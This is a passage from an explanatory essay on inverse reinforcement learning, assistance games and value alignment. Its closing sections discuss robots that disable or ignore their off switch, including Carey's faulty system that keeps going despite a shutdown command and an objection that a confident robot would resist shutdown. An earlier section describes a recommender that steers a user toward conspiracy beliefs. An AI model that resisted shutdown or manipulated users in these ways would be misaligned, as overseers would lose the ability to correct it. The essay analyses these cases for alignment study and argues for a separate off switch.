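Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network that imitates planning is less accurate than an exact planning algorithm, and the lost accuracy far outweighed the gain. An observer with an exact planner and a slightly wrong theory of human behaviour did better, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards, which should have made the task easy. The result reflects the planning networks of 2019 and doesn't show that biases are unlearnable, but Shah and colleagues concluded that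 such systems would still need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

### Several experts, none of them perfect

Another approach is to limit how much the mistakes can reduce the expert's return, without describing the mistakes themselves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect experts and assumes an upper bound on how far each one falls short of the best possible return. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every expert stays within its bound.

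In the steering problem, the expert who overrates the motor incurs a total cost 10.2 per cent above the minimum under the true weights. If the observer knows only that the excess is at most 11 per cent, the ratio of the weights, q/r, could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 1.05. That range includes both the true value of 1 and the mistaken estimate of 0.29.

Now add an expert with the same weights who thinks the motor is half as strong as it is. This expert removes 78 per cent of the error per step, at an excess cost of 4.5 per cent. If the observer knows that this excess is at most 5 per cent, q/r must be at least 0.96. Together, the two experts narrow the ratio to between 0.96 and 1.05, although neither steers well and the observer knows nothing about their beliefs. (Kim and colleagues limit the loss itself on a fixed reward scale, but percentages serve the same purpose here.)

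The result depends on how tight the bounds are. If the observer knows only that the excess costs are at most 15 and 10 per cent, the range widens to 0.68–1.37. The result also depends on the experts making different mistakes. If both experts had overrated their motors, the observer could not rule out low ratios.

Kim and colleagues prove that adding experts can only shrink the set of surviving reward functions, as long as the bounds are correct. If the experts vary enough and the bounds are close to their real shortfalls, the set can approach the one a perfect expert would give. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts. In one test each expert knew a single shortcut, and in the other each knew one more than the last, so the twentieth knew them all. The table shows how much the best policy falls short under the inferred rewards, where 0 is ideal.

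| Experts | Method | With 1 expert | With 20 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one shortcut | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy gains almost nothing from 20 experts who each know a different shortcut. It gives high rewards to whatever the experts do often, and at any given shortcut, 19 of the 20 take the longer route.

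The team also trained a small language model to judge arithmetic answers, using up to five simulated experts, each limited to one of five tools. The model rated the right answer above a near miss 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum entropy. In both tests, the researchers chose what the experts didn't know.

The bounds also exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, since experts who are good at a task would be terrible at its opposite. They don't exclude a reward function that gives everything the same score, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the remaining reward functions, the one under which the experts most outperform a policy known to be poor.

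Both the bounds and the choice of a poor policy are assumptions about what the experts want that can't be inferred from their behaviour alone. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the resulting system performs, which still requires someone to judge what counts as performing well.

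## Is what an expert does the same as what the expert values?

An observer can misread an expert's choices by not recording what the expert was responding to, even if the expert makes no mistakes and the observer has the right behavioural model. Suppose a driver can get to work by a short road past a school or by a slightly longer road around it. On the 190 school days in the working year, the driver takes the longer road because children are crossing. On the other 60 working days, the driver takes the short road. If a learner records only the roads taken, its data show the longer road on 76 per cent of trips. If it treats the driver as Boltzmann-rational, it infers that the driver values the longer road about 1.15 units (ln(190/60)) more than the short one.

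A system that acts on this estimate takes the longer road on holidays, when nobody is crossing, and drives past children on all other streets. The learner needs data on when children are present. Ten more years of the same trips would only make the figure of 1.15 more precise. Giving every road its own reward, as Google Maps does, wouldn't help either, because the reward for the school road would still be an average over days with and without children.

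### When the learner lacks a feature

A learner could at least detect that its list of features is incomplete. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that estimates the weights on the known features together with a confidence level. Confidence is high if the person's movements are nearly optimal under some set of weights. If the movements look almost random under every set of weights, confidence is low, and the person probably cares about something that isn't on the list.

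Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The researchers asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but distance from the person wasn't one of the robot's three features. Those features did include its hand's distance from the table and from the laptop. The method worked from one starting position, correctly giving low confidence to every set of weights on the features. From another, some people's paths also happened to stay well clear of the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people passed close to the laptop, and pooling all 12 paths reduced the false confidence but didn't eliminate it.

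The same idea works when someone pushes the arm to correct it. Suppose the robot takes into account only height above the table, and a sideways push of 5 units also lowers the arm a little. If a push of 1 unit straight down would have lowered it as much, most of the person's effort is unexplained. The method's confidence is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two pushes, here 25 − 1 = 24. If the smallest sufficient push were 4.9 units, the difference would be about 1, and the confidence about 24 times higher.

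In a second study, also with 12 people, this method did significantly better than one that treated every push as reliable when the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, such as the cup's angle. It did no worse when the robot had the right feature. But ignoring a push that the method can't explain doesn't teach the robot to hold the cup upright. The method also can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong behavioural model, and a longer list of features makes it more likely that some false explanation will fit.

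### When the right feature is there but the data hide it

A complete list of features isn't enough if the examples are too alike. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave reward functions all the necessary measurements and trained them on more than 52,000 comparisons between simulated robot movements. The table shows how often each learned reward picked the better of two new movements, and how often robots succeeded when trained on the learned reward or the true one.

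| Task | Comparisons judged correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving towards the mouth looked the same as moving towards the back of the head. As a result, the learned reward favoured carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. The new comparisons didn't expose this error because they came from the same kinds of movement as the training examples.

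Copying actions instead of inferring rewards doesn't avoid the problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot trained to pull a book from a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull usually appeared against a white background. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, which then fell, and it succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. Identifying the demonstrations that caused this and rebalancing the training data raised the success rate to 84 per cent.

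Another remedy is to change the scene. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), a robot arm should avoid a laptop that has a cup beside it. Moving the arm away from the laptop also moves it away from the cup, and none of the models tested could learn from these corrections that only the laptop mattered. The researchers then replayed the arm's movement unchanged while moving the laptop. From these examples, one model learned roughly the right area to avoid, while the others marked too wide an area or failed to connect it with the laptop. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so it isn't clear whether ordinary users would move the right objects. For the driver, the equivalent is to watch the same road without the children.

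The learner can also ask about what the demonstrations leave unclear. If a robot's distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the distance, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people gave extra demonstrations to a robot that had learned too little about one feature. They already knew all four things that mattered in the task. The table shows how much the extra demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's choices, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst movements in the test set.

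| What people received before demonstrating again | Change |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the neglected feature | +0.021 |

The changes are small, but more demonstrations helped only when people knew what to demonstrate. In the last condition, the researchers also gave the named feature extra weight when learning from the new demonstrations. The robot always named the right feature because the researchers had chosen it. In practice, the robot would have to identify the feature itself, and it could only name features already on its list.

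### Inferring unspoken rules

Experts avoid some things because a rule forbids them. Constraint inference is used to identify states that experts may not enter, whatever they would gain. If a learner represented a forbidden street by a large penalty, a large enough reward at the other end would outweigh the penalty. Constraint inference can also separate rules from preferences, since cautious and hurried drivers choose different routes but face the same one-way streets.

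Inferring experts' values from their choices depends on which options they had. Suppose three routes are equally good and a driver never takes the third in ten trips. If all three are open, any particular sequence of ten choices has probability (1/3)¹⁰. If the third is closed, any sequence of the other two has probability (1/2)¹⁰, which is 58 times as high. But if the third route is so unpleasant that the driver would take it only once in 20 trips, closing it makes the observed trips only 1.7 times as probable. A method that infers rules such as "the third route is closed" therefore needs a threshold for how much more probable a rule must make the observed choices.

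Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to infer the preferences and constraints of simulated walkers from 20 paths across a grid of 36 squares. Half the paths came from walkers that liked grass and half from walkers that liked rocks, and no walker could enter water. The paths weren't labelled by type of walker. The method repeatedly sorted them into two groups, fitted reward weights to each group, and marked an unvisited square as forbidden if forbidding it made all the paths sufficiently more probable. It correctly marked the water, but also several ordinary squares that no walker had happened to visit.

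More varied paths would remove many of these false rules. But the method can also miss real rules that experts sometimes break, because it considers only squares that no expert has entered. One recorded ambulance trip down a bus lane would make the lane look open to everyone.

Even a perfect map of forbidden places would not show who forbade them or why. A delivery driver may avoid the school road because of a low bridge, a traffic law or the company's policy. The reason matters when a system works for someone else, because the bridge stops every tall van but the policy binds only that company's drivers. Watching the driver off duty in the same van would help show whether the policy is the reason, but the driver might still follow it out of habit or because it seems right.

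### Sen's objection to revealed preference

Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the idea in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), using the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve less time if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they think that is how people should behave. An observer who assumes that choices reveal preferences will infer that each prisoner cares about the other's sentence, when each may care only about his own.

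In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone who is distressed by another person's torture and tries to stop it acts from sympathy. Someone who feels no worse for knowing about it, but tries to stop it because they think it is wrong, acts from commitment. The driver could go around the school for either reason. If the driver acts from sympathy, the detour spares them some distress. If they act from commitment, it takes time and makes them no happier. Sen concluded that a single ranking of options can't represent a person's choices, welfare and moral judgements, and he called someone who had only one ranking for all these purposes a "rational fool".

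Some economists reply that revealed preference was never meant to describe motives. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer treat utility as a summary of people's choices, which economists can test against other choices, and leave feelings to psychology. Choices are also useful evidence because people make them all the time and usually have to give something up, which they don't when they answer a survey. Rawat and Rust add that economists who infer preferences can estimate how a new policy would affect people's welfare, which they couldn't do from a summary of past behaviour alone.

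The defence works best for prediction. A model that includes children as a feature can predict the driver's detours whether they come from sympathy or commitment. Estimating welfare requires the further assumption that people choose what is best for themselves, which Sen disputes. A system that acts for the driver also needs more than a prediction. If a committed driver asks for the most pleasant route, past detours are poor evidence of which route that is, because they reflect what the driver thinks a car should do near a school.

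### What should the system follow?

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates six things that a system might follow.

| The system follows a person's | It does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person says | It may take the words too literally, as with King Midas |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means | The person may be misinformed or mean harm |
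| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | People act from addiction, malice or low expectations |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | An informed person may still want to do harm |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in the person's interest |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Someone must choose the values |

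Inverse reinforcement learning fits most naturally in the third row. Gabriel points out that behaviour is reliable evidence only about choices people have faced, so it reveals little about rare emergencies. Gabriel also cites Sen's later observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to accept deprivation more easily than others. For example, a job-matching system that learned from such people's applications might keep offering them worse jobs. Training it on more of their applications wouldn't correct this, because low expectations affect all of them.

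An observer could instead infer what people would choose if they knew more and reasoned better, but this requires a theory of how to correct their choices, and even a fully informed person may want to hurt others. Gabriel favours values partly because they can combine several of the rows. A system might follow a person's wishes except where this would harm someone else, a limit Gabriel takes from John Stuart Mill. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a later report Gabriel co-wrote, describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences aren't enough.

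Having the system imitate a moral expert still involves choosing values, because someone has to pick the expert and the behaviour to include in the data. Gabriel argues that facts about what people do or believe can't by themselves establish what they ought to do, because people can be wrong.

### Roles instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong foundation for alignment because people construct them from values and reasons. An observer who knows only that someone prefers one film to another doesn't know whether the person found the preferred film funnier, more beautiful or just shorter. Without the reason, the observer can't tell what the person would choose from a different set of films.

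They describe a person making a decision by first judging the options separately by each value, then weighing the values against one another where possible, and then acting. The weighing sometimes fails. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. Someone may prefer neither without finding the two equally good. If the options were equally good, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better flat, would make it the preferred option, but it may not. A reward function has to give each option a number, so it always treats one as better or both as equal. Someone who can't rank the two options violates the first von Neumann–Morgenstern condition, that a person can compare any two prospects, so no reward function fits their preferences exactly.

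Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for systems that only do jobs such as grocery shopping or trip planning, where people can usually trade price against quality or time against comfort. For broader systems, they propose following the standards of a social role, which the people affected should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, recognises when a choice is hard and helps the person think it through without pretending to know the answer. It gives the person's values some priority over immediate requests and refuses to harm others.

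A system can use an expert's demonstrations to learn the expert's own preferences or the standards of the expert's role. Suppose it watches taxi drivers, some of whom like routes that pass their favourite cafés. A system that adopted their preferences would take those routes too, while one that learned the standards of a good taxi driver would ignore the cafés and would slow down near a school even if both driver and passenger were in a hurry.

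A defender of preferences could reply that role standards are just preferences about how people in a role should behave. A utility function over whole histories could include them, just as it could include a preference for keeping promises. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions can describe much more than step-by-step rewards can. But they answer that utility functions are impossible to infer without further limits, because a function that rewards whatever the person did always fits.

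A second reply, which is harder to answer, is that a system that learns standards from people's judgements or behaviour faces the same problems of inference. If every taxi driver exceeds the speed limit by 10 per cent, demonstrations alone can't show whether this is an accepted part of the job or a shared fault. Roles can also be unfair, as when a servant is expected never to object. Negotiating the standards deals with this only if the people with least power have a real say. The proposal therefore describes better what the system should learn, but someone still has to decide who sets the standards.

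### Values that change

People's values also change, sometimes because of the system meant to serve them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change from step to step, partly in response to the system's actions.

In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0 for the original Bob, showing him conspiracy theories at ten steps in a row gives these totals:

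| Whose judgement counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |

A recommender system that maximises clicks over time roughly follows the first row, because each click comes from the person as they are at that moment. If it plans over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert Bob. Planning only one step ahead would prevent this, but it can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later.

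Relying on Bob's original judgement works here, but not in general. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him believing in them, even if he begins to have doubts. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was unhappy throughout.

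Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such cases and found that each either could encourage questionable influence or was too cautious to be much use. One of the most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the only option it allows is doing nothing. It could also rule out good teaching when the pupil doesn't yet see the point of the lessons.

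No amount of data about Bob can show whether the influence on him is acceptable, because that depends on which changes people regard as legitimate. If he had come to love exercise classes he hated at first, rather than conspiracy theories, the numbers could be identical, but many people would approve of the influence. Better data would help the system predict how Bob will change, but it would also help the system change him.

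Preference changes are easier to handle when they come from learning a fact, because a system can aim for what the person would want once they knew it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution, because preferences also change through new commitments, gradual drift or oppressive surroundings, and the later preferences needn't be better informed than the earlier ones.

### Experts who disagree

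When experts disagree, pooling their demonstrations can produce a reward function that fits none of them. If half the drivers take the motorway on 88 per cent of trips and the other half on 12 per cent, the pooled rate is 50 per cent, and the learner infers that drivers have no preference about the motorway. Collecting more trips per driver, or sorting drivers into groups as in the grid of grass and rocks, would correct this, and each driver could then have a suitable route.

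Grouping doesn't help when the same choice applies to everyone. Suppose a town must choose one speed limit for the school road, and an observer has inferred how much commuters and parents value each option.

| Speed limit | Commuters | Parents | Sum | Sum if parents' numbers are ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 km/h | 7 | 7 | 14 | 77 |
| 20 km/h | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

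The best limit is 30 in one calculation and 20 in the other. But multiplying the parents' numbers by ten doesn't change any choice they would make, so their behaviour can't show which column is right.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi is the usual argument for adding utilities in this way. Suppose every person and the system satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, everyone has the same beliefs, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person should imagine being equally likely to be anyone. But equal weights have no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

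There are also alternatives to adding up everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider giving copyright holders a veto over copies of their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to it. Those people often know more about the harm, and giving them more weight is also partly a moral choice to put them first.

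Observation could establish how many drivers go around the school road, whether they still do on holidays, how long the detour takes and how many injuries it prevents. But whether parents' concerns should outweigh commuters' time is a question about whose values count. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people with different moral beliefs to choose principles, rather than to discover the true moral theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let different systems follow different standards, each agreed by the people it affects. That is easier for personal assistants than for cars, because children crossing a road can't choose which company's standards apply to the next car.

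## Can a system act well while it is unsure of its objective?

Most of the methods described so far give the system one reward function to optimise, even when the evidence fits many. A system could instead keep all the candidates that fit, give each a probability, and look for actions that are acceptable under all of them. When the candidates rank actions differently, it could ask a question or wait for a correction. How well this works depends on which candidates the system starts with and how it interprets what people do.

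### A written reward as evidence

Designers mostly write reward functions by trial and error, watching what the system does in the situations they have thought of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a written reward function is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence of what they want in others. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring the true reward from the written one and the environment it was meant for.

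In one example, an engineer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target, using dirt paths rather than grass where it can. She doesn't penalise lava because it never occurs to her that the robot will encounter any. A robot that takes her reward function literally will drive into lava if that is the shortest route.

The method assumes that designers are likelier to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward:

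P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true return in training)

The return here comes from the behaviour that the written reward produces, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose Alice's training map offers two routes to the target, one over six squares of dirt and one over four squares of grass. Every square costs 1 point for the time it takes. Alice may also want to charge 1 extra point for each square of grass, and a square of lava may be worth −10 or +10 to her. The robot considers the four combinations equally likely at first. Alice then writes a reward function that sends the robot over the dirt, when she could have written one that sends it over the grass. With β = 1, the probabilities are:

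| Possible true reward | Return on dirt | Return on grass | Chance Alice writes what she wrote | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass bad, lava bad | −6 | −8 | 88% | 44% |
| Grass bad, lava good | −6 | −8 | 88% | 44% |
| Grass harmless, lava bad | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |
| Grass harmless, lava good | −6 | −4 | 12% | 6% |

The probability that Alice dislikes grass rises from 50 to 88 per cent, but the probability that she dislikes lava stays at 50. Any number she wrote for lava would have produced the same behaviour on a map without lava, so the number is no evidence of whether she dislikes it.

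The third step of this calculation, finding the chance that Alice would write one reward function and not another, takes a lot of computation in real problems. The robot has to compare the written reward with everything else Alice could have written, and solve a planning problem for each alternative. The researchers tried two shortcuts. One compares the written reward with a small random sample of alternatives. The other works out how the robot would behave in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if an expert had demonstrated it β times, and applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

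### Planning for the worst candidate

Uncertainty about lava makes no difference to a robot that only maximises its average reward. Suppose that on a new map, Alice's robot can reach the target by a four-square route with one square of lava or a ten-square route entirely over dirt.

| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −14 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
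| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

If the robot chose the route with the highest average reward, it would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had it draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route whose lowest score across the sample was highest, which is the detour.

Worst-case planning can go wrong because it compares scores from different reward functions. Subtracting 30 points from both routes in the "+10" column leaves that candidate's preference for the lava unchanged at 16 points. But the worst scores become −24 for the lava and −40 for the detour, so the robot drives into the lava. The candidates' scores therefore need a common reference point. In the researchers' trials, the reference point that worked best was the average of what the robot would encounter in training under the written reward.

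The method was tested on simulated grids. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the simplest test, the robot could recognise lava. In another, it had two sensors that agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava. One sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In both tests, the cautious robot drove onto lava in a much smaller share of runs than a robot that took the written reward literally.

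In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements of each square. The designer wanted +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as in the simple tests. But when the robot first had to classify every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier could not label a square as unfamiliar, and it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

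These tests simulated the designers, using a simple model of their errors, and every candidate reward was a weighted sum of features. Caution can also make a robot avoid good things. Alice's robot would make the same detour around a pot of gold, because the worst case for anything unfamiliar is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer about such cases.

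Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give an example in which asking is clearly right. An assistant has to book a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest one but has usually bought cheap ones. With the paper's toy prices, the best flight depends on what an hour of her time is worth:

| Price | Duration | Best if an hour is worth |
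|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 hours | less than $0.25 |
| $2 | 5 hours | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6 | 2 hours | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9 | 1 hour | more than $3 |

In the example, Alice's words suggest $9 an hour and her past purchases suggest 11 cents. Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities from the two sources. If both sources give narrow estimates and at least one is wrong, every candidate value looks nearly impossible and the result is meaningless. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would instead spread the probability over the values in between, so that all four flights remain possible choices until Alice answers. But an assistant that doubted everything would never stop asking, so their main method relies on the sources where they lead to the same behaviour. It will be wrong whenever the sources share a mistake.

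### A game with one shared score

A robot that can ask questions does more than observe, and the person it watches has a reason to act differently too. The 2016 paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the robot and the person together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning. If it adopted the person's reward function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. Scoring the robot on how well the person does easily fixes this. The harder problem is that making coffee quickly is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is and what to do if the pot has been left on the hot plate.

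In their game, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world. Only the person knows the reward parameters, θ, but both know the initial probability of each value. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action and a_R is the robot's. The rules don't require the person to teach or the robot to learn, but they do so when it increases the shared reward.

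The paper's example is a small office-supplies business. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more, so an expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 more.

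| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains about 4. In general, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ) and making one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert acting alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that demonstrations are expert behaviour.

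"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared two ways for a simulated person to demonstrate a task by steering a robot around a grid, using 500 random reward functions with 3 or 10 features. The robot inferred the reward from each demonstration by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. An expert went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed, so the robot learned where that place was and little else. A teacher chose a path whose features resembled those the robot would expect under the true reward, which often meant visiting several good places. The robot did significantly better after the teacher's demonstrations on all three measures, including the reward it later lost by acting on its estimate. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the person as fairly reliable. If it modelled the person as acting randomly, it learned nothing, and if it modelled the person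 as perfect, many different rewards predicted the same path, which made them hard to tell apart.

A robot that expects expert behaviour can sometimes make teaching impossible. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. They have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. One shape, an L, needs one block on top and one at the side, while the other needs both at the side.

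Suppose the person wants the other shape, and the robot gives it a probability b of 25 per cent. The person puts a block at the side. An expert building the other shape would always do this, and one building an L would do it half the time, so the probability of the other shape rises to 2b/(1 + b), or 40 per cent. An L is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have given the L a probability of 100 per cent. Whenever b is below a third, nothing the person does can get the right shape built.

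The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to teach it the goal. Someone who wanted an L could have made that clear by building upwards, so the robot takes a block at the side to mean the other shape. It then becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed before. The proof covers games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. It also assumes that the person chooses moves to make the goal clear. Someone who wants an L but puts the first block at the side without thinking will get the wrong shape from this robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this worry, but argue that the change still gives the person more control over the result.

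### Why leave the off switch alone?

Switching a robot off is also a signal about what a person wants. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a short game to show when a robot has reason to heed that signal. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off for a score of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

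Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the robot doesn't know which. The table gives the robot's expected score when the person always judges the action correctly and when the person does so 90 per cent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
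| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot has any doubt. The person stops the robot only when stopping is an improvement, so the robot loses nothing by allowing it. If the person can make mistakes, waiting is better only when the person is more likely than the robot to be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version for any beliefs about the action's worth, and show that a robot with no doubt should defer only to a perfectly rational person. Their model of human error is more optimistic than the table's because it assumes that people rarely make mistakes when much is at stake.

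Some researchers don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead the car to deny an off switch to an adult it wrongly judged to be confused. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a dispute over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown command is desirable or a fault.

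Later work found further conditions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot can have a reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational, because a person who lacks some of the robot's information will sometimes stop an action that the robot knows to be good. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions that guarantee an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything the person has observed. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the premise that a robot would want information from the person at all, and adds that a robot that did might not be certain of learning people's actual preferences.

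### Confident and wrong

The robot decides whether to wait based on how confident it is, so the person's safety depends on whether that confidence is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programming error makes the robot confident without justification. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. One system in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

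The faulty system prefers the risky action whatever it learns about θ. In the 5 per cent of cases where the system is faulty and θ is 1, the action actually loses 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, no instructions from the person can bring the average above zero. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system, though unsure about θ, has no doubt about the sign and so expects to do better by carrying on.

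A system built to always obey the shutdown command would earn 0.9 on average, because the person would ask for the safe action and shut down any system that took the other one. Even this fails if the system can avoid situations where the command works. Carey also considers rewarding the system for shutting down. A large reward makes working systems shut down too. A reward equal to what the system would otherwise expect fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial gain. Carey would rather rely on one small, verified module than on the whole prior and reward model being right.

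Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes a related objection, which applies to systems without bugs, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replying to Russell's research centre at Berkeley. In the table above, a robot that is 80 per cent confident waits for a person who is right 90 per cent of the time. If it watches people until it is 95 per cent confident, it stops waiting. Once it has learned all it can, it has no more reason to defer than a robot with a fixed objective. A robot that can foresee this may also resist being switched off today, so that it can finish learning and act on what it finds.

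Defenders reply that if the robot really is right 95 per cent of the time, people are better off when it overrules them. They attribute the harm to a robot that is confident but mistaken, for instance because its prior assigned the true reward zero probability. On this view the objection is about wrong priors, and a robot that never rules out the true reward will usually keep some doubt. Critics answer that an off switch is there for the case in which the designers got the prior wrong, and that nobody knows how to write a prior that reliably leads to what people value.

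The critics have the stronger argument about the off switch. Considering several possible objectives protects only against errors that the designers allowed for, such as an unknown value for lava. The results on mistaken experts show how easily an observer with a wrong behavioural model becomes confident of the wrong reward. This is a reason to have a separate switch as well, though uncertainty may still reduce mistakes before anyone needs the switch.

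### Ten to the power of 400 houses

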